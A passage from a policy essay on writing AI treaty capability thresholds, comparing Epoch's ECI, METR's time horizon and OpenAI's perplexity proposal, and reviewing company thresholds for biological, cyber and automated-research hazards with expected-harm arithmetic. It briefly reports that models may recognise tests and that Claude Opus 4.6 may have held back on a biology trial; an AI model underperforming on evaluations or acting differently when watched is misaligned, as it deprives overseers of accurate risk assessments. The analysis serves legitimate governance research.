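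Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for particular fields, including software engineering, mathematics and cyber security, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to follow long-term trends. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with human test-takers and four separate skills. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single order of difficulty cannot be right for both. Comparisons between groups of models have the same problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, so any single figure for the gap would be wrong for most capabilities.

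The index also becomes less precise when models approach the top score on its hardest tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index that uses one very hard mathematics benchmark, the top tier of FrontierMath. A model that scores 50% has an estimated ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a model that scores 95% has an estimated ECI of 176, give or take 4. The second margin is about five times as wide because the curve is nearly flat there, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability. The index can measure the strongest models only if people keep writing harder tests.

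### METR's time horizon

An ECI score means little to someone who does not follow AI benchmarks. METR's measure, the time horizon, is easier to explain to a diplomat because its unit is time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

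METR assembles tasks with a clear result, mostly in software engineering and related technical work, and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on each task several times and records how often it succeeds. Models generally succeed more often on tasks that people finish quickly, so METR fits a smooth curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. One way to write the curve is:

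chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S-shape as Epoch's, but uses task length instead of difficulty.

A hypothetical model with h equal to two hours and k equal to 1 would succeed half the time on a two-hour task, 80% of the time on a 30-minute task and 20% of the time on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon would therefore be 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A treaty would have to state which of the two it meant. It would also have to state that the hours refer to how long a task takes a person, because the model might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes or run for much longer.

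Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own results, whereas METR sets difficulty in advance by timing people, which gives its numbers a meaning outside the test. METR's method relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is false for some kinds of task. Its measure is also narrower than the ECI. A model could have a time horizon of a full working day in software and be useless at planning a laboratory experiment.

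Still, the two scales have agreed fairly well. Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had tested and fitted a formula that converts capability into a time horizon. It accounted for 85% of the variation:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C here is on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates 3.5 minutes and 214 minutes (about three and a half hours). Some agreement is expected because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to many of the same models, but the match does suggest that both measures reflect much the same progress.

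The conversion also magnifies differences, so a modest error in C would become a large error in hours. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Under the formula, a gain of that size multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

### Why METR cannot measure the strongest models reliably

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. When GPT-4 was new, nearly all the tasks in a suite like METR's were too long for it, and the short ones fixed the lower end of the fitted curve. The strongest models of 2026 succeed on most of METR's tasks, so their 50% point lies near or beyond the longest ones, and its position depends heavily on the shape METR assumes for the curve. That is probably part of why a correction to METR's modelling in March 2026 cut its estimates for recent models by as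 much as 20%.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and stated that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" could be 17 hours or several weeks, and the difference would probably matter in a treaty.

Longer tasks would extend the range, but they are expensive. METR has to find a skilled person, preferably more than one, to spend, say, three weeks on a task, and then has to score an open-ended result automatically or pay someone to judge it. Models also keep improving while this work is done. A treaty could set its threshold at eight hours, where the measure works, but the strongest models have already passed it.

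### How perplexity works

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. Developers measure perplexity on the base model, using text that was not in its training data.

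Testers take a passage of N tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the testers note the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss. Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1, so its perplexity would be 1 and its log-perplexity 0.

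Better prediction also means better compression, because a computer can store text in less space if it can predict what comes next. This is why Pachocki, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as building a compressor. He argues that the abilities people notice in AI mostly come from this one process. Later techniques, such as prompting and reinforcement learning, bring out abilities the base model already has.

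### OpenAI's November 2026 proposal

In a post that The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward, figures that AI companies normally treat as trade secrets. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training.

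The figures below convert Pachocki's numbers on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural ones.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cyber security and mathematics |
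| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further new abilities expected |

OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, solutions to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another after the company moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

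The whole table covers a narrow range of log-perplexity. The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that resolves research problems in mathematics are 0.23 apart, and the window that most concerns Pachocki is only 0.02 wide. If a treaty set a limit in that window, inspectors would have to measure log-perplexity to within about 0.01.

Pachocki proposes common limits under which developers would stop at an agreed level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects present methods of checking models to get worse as models become better at recognising when they are being tested. He also thinks AI could help produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring could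 improve. The industry would set a first limit, specify what developers must achieve before exceeding it, and eventually develop a series of further limits.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the plan does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS adds that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

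Eight days later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published a statement credited to Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) gives its title as "People must remain in control of the future". In it, OpenAI says there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can change as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. It also says developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and considers it, used with other evaluations, the most promising basis for such thresholds. It says the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

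Perplexity fits the second principle much better than the first. There is no standard figure for how well people predict the next token of OpenAI's code, and one would be a poor measure of human intelligence. A log-perplexity of 0.70 therefore does not place a model above or below people in general, although the term "model IQ" suggests such a comparison. In an essay OpenAI published in September, Pachocki himself wrote that the intelligence of these systems "is not directly comparable to human intelligence". He added that an AI could become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people in enough abilities, without matching all of them.

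### Pachocki's own reservations

In the post, Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, so their figures are not comparable. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses advances made outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without changing its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

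Because the floor is unknown, a treaty's drafters can't tell how much of the possible improvement a model has made. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.60, it has removed more than a third of the removable error, but if the floor is 0.30, it has removed about an eighth. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger leaps in ability. Limits at equal intervals, such as 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, would then unintentionally allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

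Two companies can report different log-perplexities for equally good models on the same test text if their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, and that the negative log probabilities add up to 1,000 for each. One company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 1.00. The other's splits it into 1,100, which gives 0.91. This difference is slightly bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's figures. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this particular problem.

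### How others responded

The critics mostly welcomed the publication but doubted the measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several metrics but says it misses "at least half the picture" because it only covers pretraining. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who considers perplexity a natural thing to track and to build limits around. Another METR employee thought it much better than compute, since much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

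Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the published figures behind OpenAI's own curve may not correct for the company's change of tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the later models would look worse than they are, and the change would explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. One of his objections is that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code could make their general progress look faster than it was. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but does not rule it out, partly because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

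Perplexity is also open to objections in principle. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different labs are not directly comparable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the first objection. It finds that perplexity favours a more confident model only if the model's accuracy has risen to match, so the measure does not always pick the more accurate of two models. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. One gets eight right and always gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7, so its log-perplexity is 0.53. The other gets nine right but always gives its preferred option a probability of 0.999, and its single mistake raises its log-perplexity to 0.69. Under a limit on perplexity, the first model would count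 as more advanced, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

This is a flaw in perplexity as a test of correctness, but probably a minor one for a treaty. It matters most when comparing models of similar capability, and it would not make GPT-3.5 look better than a model that solves open mathematics problems.

### How much ability can grow at a fixed perplexity

The gap left by post-training is more serious, and Ivanov tried to measure it in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models that were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and whose base models were also available. He measured each base model's perplexity on text newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. Then he fitted a formula that predicted each finished model's ECI from its release date and its base model's perplexity.

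Ivanov found that release date still mattered after he accounted for perplexity. Among models with equally good base models, ECI scores rose about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models as a whole. So about 52% of the progress continued at fixed perplexity, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that if the result carries over to the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. He cautions that it may not carry over. A cap would push every developer to put more money and staff into post-training, which might make the remaining progress faster than it was in his data. Post-training might also give diminishing returns when the base model cannot improve.

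The study is small, with 19 models, and newer models tend to have better base models, so it can only roughly separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the date. But a cap would allow large gains even if the true share were at the lower end. At 6.9 points a year, models under the cap would gain about 20 points in three years, the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale.

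Ivanov's work partly answers Ord's objection about code. He measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the estimate hardly changed. This is reassuring about the measure in general, but it does not settle whether OpenAI's curve has the right shape, because Ivanov could not test OpenAI's base models.

### The same models on three scales

The disagreement between the scales is easiest to see in the models that OpenAI released between 2023 and 2025.

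| Scale | GPT-4 (2023) | Late-2025 comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | About 0.91 | GPT-5.2: little different | Very small |
| ECI | About 126 | GPT-5.2: about 154 | Up about 28 points |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | GPT-5: 214 minutes | About 60 times longer |

The ECI figures come from Epoch AI, the time horizons from METR's January table and the comparison of perplexities from Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in this period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch's data support this conclusion. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. Perplexity would show little or none of this difference.

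The scales can also rank models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was much larger than its predecessors but lacked the reasoning training. Mowshowitz calls it the exception to the flat stretch and roughly level with the much later GPT-5.5, so GPT-4.5 was ahead of GPT-5.2 by perplexity. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, it scores 2.09, well behind GPT-5 at 2.65 and slightly behind o1-mini, a small reasoning model, at 2.16.

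Suppose governments had decided in 2023 that no company should go much beyond GPT-4, and had written the limit as a log-perplexity of 0.90. OpenAI might have needed only minor changes to build something like GPT-5.2 within that limit, while GPT-4.5, a weaker model, would have broken it. A limit of 130 on the ECI would have stopped both. A compute limit would have much the same problem as the perplexity limit unless it also counted the compute developers use after pretraining.

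A treaty that tried to slow progress instead of stopping it at a fixed point would face a similar disagreement between scales. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, and progress on METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. Both scales indicate an acceleration, but a limit on the rate of improvement would have taken effect at different times and been more or less strict depending on the scale.

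One large advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it during pretraining and stop when the model reaches the limit. An ECI or a time horizon is available only after somebody has finished the model, tested it and made a fair effort to bring out its abilities. That is too late if the treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building certain models. A low-perplexity base model also gives developers more to work with if they train the finished model further after its official test.

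The choice depends on what the parties want to control. Perplexity is a better measure of the base model, and the ECI is a better measure of what the finished model can do. If a treaty must use one number to assign duties to finished models, it should be something like the ECI, because perplexity barely separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2 and so cannot sort models into sensible tiers. Perplexity would be more useful for a ceiling on new training runs, provided that a second limit applied to the finished model. OpenAI likewise says that developers should use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

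### Tiers described in words

Some schemes rank models without a score. The best known, proposed by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Levels of AGI* (2023), compares systems with people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and the levels above that correspond to the top 10%, the top 1% and better than everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one kind of task, and a general version, for systems that do most kinds of mental work. *Levels of AGI* placed the ChatGPT of the time at the "emerging" level of general AI.

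These levels compare systems with people, which perplexity and the ECI do not, and a legislator can understand them immediately. But applying them still requires tests, and the parties would have to agree on which tasks make up "most" mental work and which skilled adults to compare the system with. The highest level also includes every system better than all people, so the scheme could not help with OpenAI's question of how far beyond people a system should go.

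In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, instead treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He sorts systems partly by how many of the three they have. A system strong in only one faces lighter rules than one strong in all three. Unlike the numerical scales, this approach separates a clever model that only answers questions from one that pursues goals on its own for days, which poses different problems. But it does not consider what the ability is for. Model C is highly capable in biology but neither general nor autonomous, so it would again end up in the same low tier as a chess program.

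## How is a threshold written for one hazard?

A hazard-specific listing needs a separate threshold for each hazard. The frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already contain thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research, and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also contain them for cyber attack. No government negotiated these company policies, but treaty drafters would probably start from their wording.

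### The wording in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, sets two thresholds for each hazard. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording when it assessed its GPT-6 Astra model in September.

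*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) reproduces the other companies' thresholds from version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (April 2026) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). The table paraphrases all three policies.

| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower threshold | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
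| Biological and chemical weapons, upper threshold | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without people | Significantly helps, for example, expert-backed teams to do far more damage than COVID-19 did | None |
| Cyber attack, lower threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
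| Cyber attack, upper threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None | None |
| Automated AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Doubles the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

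The companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold. All three describe someone with modest training or resources who wants to make a weapon, but they agree more on this description than on a measurement. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower threshold, that the upper one, read literally, would already cover many models, and that the company would probably revise the text.

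Words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" cause much of this trouble. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used subjective terms without measurable conditions. OpenAI does define "severe harm", as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. That definition explains why a hazard is on OpenAI's list, but a tester cannot use it to determine when a model has reached High.

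When the evidence has been unclear, the companies have treated their models as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it was, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A treaty would have to specify whether developers must do this. If an inspector has to prove that a model has crossed a vague threshold, few models will ever be classified as over it, but if developers have to prove the opposite, many harmless models probably will be.

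OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under laws such as the EU AI Act. Unlike the separate *Preparedness Framework*, it relies on the compute thresholds in those laws. OpenAI therefore already sorts its models by hazard for its own purposes and by training compute for regulators.

### Ability and added harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, regardless of who has access to it or what attackers could do without it. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Testers can check a model against OpenAI's thresholds in a laboratory, but to apply Google DeepMind's threshold they would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much more damage they would do with it.

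Some thresholds mix the two approaches. OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes an ability, but it measures the model's help against the tools that people had in 2021. Without a fixed baseline like this, each developer could argue that its model adds little to what a rival has already released. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

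A model can cross an ability threshold while staying well below a harm threshold. For example, a model that can attack a well-defended network by itself may add almost no harm if only a few vetted security firms can use it. The method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quantifies added harm to show how large this gap can be.

### Calculating expected harm

The calculation starts with one type of attack and multiplies three quantities:

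expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds through one type of attack is the estimated harm in a world with the model minus the estimated harm in a world without it. Adding up these differences for every type of attack gives the total harm the model adds.

Most serious attacks happen in stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

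Suppose attackers attempt a three-stage attack 1,000 times a year. Their chances of success at the three stages are 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of attempts succeed. Each success does $2 million of damage, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. A developer then releases a model that can carry out all three stages without help. It raises the chance of success at the middle stage from 40% to 80%, which doubles the overall success rate to 20%, and it leads attackers to make 500 more attempts a year. Expected harm rises to 1,500 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $600 million a year, so the model adds $400 million.

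That figure assumes that anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. The method adjusts for other kinds of release by multiplying the added harm by an exposure factor. Public access counts as 1. Open weights get a higher factor, because users can remove the safeguards, and access for vetted customers gets a much lower one. With invented factors and an invented harm threshold of $500 million a year, the example gives these results:

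| Release | Exposure factor | Harm added per year | Crosses "can complete the attack unaided"? | Crosses $500 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | 0.05 | $20 million | Yes | No |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $400 million | Yes | No |
| Open weights | 2 | $800 million | Yes | Yes |

A model can also cross the harm threshold without crossing the ability threshold. A weaker model that cannot complete any stage of the attack unaided might still make it look easy enough to attract 5,000 more attempts. At the old 10% success rate, those attempts would add $1 billion a year in harm.

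So a harm threshold classifies a model together with the way its developer releases it. That makes the classification more accurate but less stable. If thieves copied the weights of the model in the first row, its added harm could suddenly rise from $20 million to $800 million without any change to the model. A treaty that relied only on added harm would have placed few duties on that model before the theft, when security mattered most.

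Multiplying the chances of getting through each stage underestimates the danger if the calculation includes only one of several routes through a stage. Two independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance together. Stages can also depend on one another in ways that a simple chain leaves out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discusses Bayesian networks, which represent these dependencies and let analysts revise their estimates as evidence arrives, but larger networks are hard to compute and to fill with reliable numbers. It also notes that the nuclear industry's version of this method works because engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model.

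### The provisional cyber threshold

The method has its best data on cyber attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on a simulated company network, where they have to get through a 32-step attack. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average, although it had a smaller computing budget than later models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February 2026 but did not complete all 32 in any of its ten attempts. Two models released that April did, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten. In a later evaluation, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

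*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* chose this range because it tests a whole attack and the strongest models had not yet mastered it. Cybench, another well-known test, was less useful because leading models already scored about 93%. Under the proposed threshold, a developer must add safeguards once its model completes the whole range at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed software setup. The rule has to specify the budget because models do better with more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

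The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. But the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, has a lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one completed run in ten would still trigger the rule. Unlucky runs are a bigger concern, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time and go unnoticed. A treaty that used this threshold would need many more attempts, or a rule that also counted nearly complete runs.

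The researchers also applied the expected-harm method. They began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided that total among ten types of attack and estimated how much a model like Mythos Preview would add to each.

| Release of a model like Mythos Preview | Estimated harm added per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $136 billion |
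| Public access | $68 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.3 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the figure that SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, uses to help define a catastrophic risk. On that basis, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. But California's figure is for a single incident, while the estimates add up a year of mostly small ones. The result also depends on the harm threshold chosen, since the $68 billion estimate for public access is far above California's figure but below OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

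These estimates are too uncertain to base a treaty obligation on. The researchers guessed the exposure factors and how to divide the $500 billion. For attacks on large companies, they took the 60% success rate from the AISI range, but multiplying their estimates for the individual stages gives 8.4%. They report this sevenfold gap as an open question. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They calculate that the estimate for public access could fall to about $31 billion if defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from simpler attacks, such as phishing and ordinary malware.

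About $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from those simpler attacks, so a model that never finished the AISI range would still add about $50 billion. The dollar estimate therefore does not explain why the threshold should be at the first complete run, since weaker models would also be far above $1 billion. The researchers instead justify the threshold by the change in what models can do, and use the harm estimates mainly to show how much the method of release matters. I think this is the right way to use them. The proposed cyber threshold is therefore based on ability, even though a harm calculation accompanies it.

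Even a rough common threshold would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards and began a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the range. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy did not tie them to any level of cyber ability, because the company had dropped its unfinished cyber entry two months earlier. Under the proposed rule, both models would have needed extra safeguards.

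### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Analysts can check their estimates for cyber attacks against breach reports and records of known software flaws. There have been almost no modern attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed a complete one, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

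*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found no biological test that the best models had not mastered, that several organisations had validated and that covered the whole process. Models have mastered some of the written tests about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%. The later stages depend more on materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and there are few agreed tests for them.

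Anthropic has run trials that measure how much its models help people with the wider process, but the results are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences between the models could all be noise. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and held back.

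The most direct evidence on beginners comes from a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models from mid-2025 while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five, so the trial gives no reason to think the models helped novices finish the work.

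The trial does not rule out a moderate effect, though. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, about ten people would have finished instead of five, and a trial of this size would miss that difference more often than not. The models tested are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Still, a model can outscore experts on written questions about laboratory work without making a beginner noticeably better at it, and a treaty threshold based only on written tests would treat the two abilities as the same.

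The expected-harm method offers an explanation. If one stage of a process has a very low chance of success, the whole process does too. For example, if three stages have a 90% chance each and a fourth has a 1% chance, the overall chance is 0.7%, and perfect help with the three easy stages would raise it only to 1%. The researchers suggest that biology is like this at present, because AI gives good help at the planning stages but physical obstacles remain at later ones.

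This is less reassuring if the supposedly easy stages were hard to begin with. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. If a novice's chance of getting the planning right rose from 20% to 80%, the overall chance would quadruple even if the physical stages got no easier. It would still be small, but quadrupling even a small chance is serious when the weapon could kill very large numbers of people. The researchers also warn that laboratory automation and specialised design tools are already weakening the physical obstacles.

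The paper describes how a biological threshold could be written if the evidence existed, but doesn't set a figure. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage and how uncertain they are, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the results showed more than, for example, a doubling of the overall chance of success, so a one-in-ten probability of such an increase would be enough. The improvement would have to come mainly from the difficult stages, because models have already made most of their gains at the easier ones.

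Nobody has published the estimates that this rule needs. A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on them in connection with the EU AI Act. Until they exist, a treaty could still have a biological entry, as the companies' policies do, but the entry would depend on a panel's judgement. The panel would need the power to act on incomplete evidence, since neither the laboratory trial nor the written tests would settle a dispute between a developer and an inspector.

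### A rate of progress for automated AI research

Automated AI research could cause harm in many ways, because AI systems might speed up AI development so much that defences against every other hazard fall behind and people can no longer understand or control new models. There is no precedent from which to estimate the number of attempts or the harm per success, so the expected-harm formula cannot be applied.

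The companies already describe this hazard largely in terms of speed. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which it explains as two years' worth of progress in one year. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several months" means three and the normal rates are the same, both thresholds represent 12 months of extra progress. A year at double speed brings 24 months of progress instead of 12, and three months at five times normal speed bring 15 months of progress instead of three.

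*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore proposes a common minimum of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The rate for a new model is:

rate = (new model's ECI − earlier model's ECI) / time between their releases

Both models must come from the same company and be the strongest it had released at the time. The threshold applies if this rate is at least five times a fixed historical rate and the releases are at least three months apart.

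The paper tests the rule on Mythos Preview, using scores that Anthropic calculated from its own selection of benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of about 44 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's models had improved by about 16 points a year. Mythos Preview's rate was about 2.7 times the historical one, well below the rule's threshold of five.

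This is a high threshold. Five times the historical rate means a gain of about 20 points in three months, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released more than a year apart. It is also less strict than Anthropic's own policy in some cases. If the 2.7 rate had continued for a full year, and automation was plausibly the cause, Anthropic's doubling threshold would have applied but the common minimum would not have.

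Parties that chose a list of separate hazards to avoid negotiating over a general index would therefore still have to negotiate over one, at least for this entry. The index has a more limited role here, because it measures how fast models improve and does not rank them by overall danger. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement on their scale depends little on which benchmarks they include, so disagreements over benchmarks should matter less for a rate than for a ranking.

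Measuring speed also has weaknesses. A company can speed up for reasons unrelated to automation, such as buying many more chips. One that has fallen far behind might gain 20 points in three months by adopting methods its rivals already use, and so cross the threshold with a model weaker than theirs. The researchers reply that fast progress is a concern whatever its cause. That is reasonable if crossing the threshold leads to an inspection, but less so if it leads to a ban.

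Another problem is that the index shows an acceleration only after it has happened. The model that crosses the threshold did not help produce the gain that testers measured, and its developer can already use it to build the next one. OpenAI's High threshold, which compares a model to a research assistant for every member of staff, could give an earlier warning. But it would be harder for outsiders to check, since only the company can see how much the model helps its researchers.

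### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" cyber threshold

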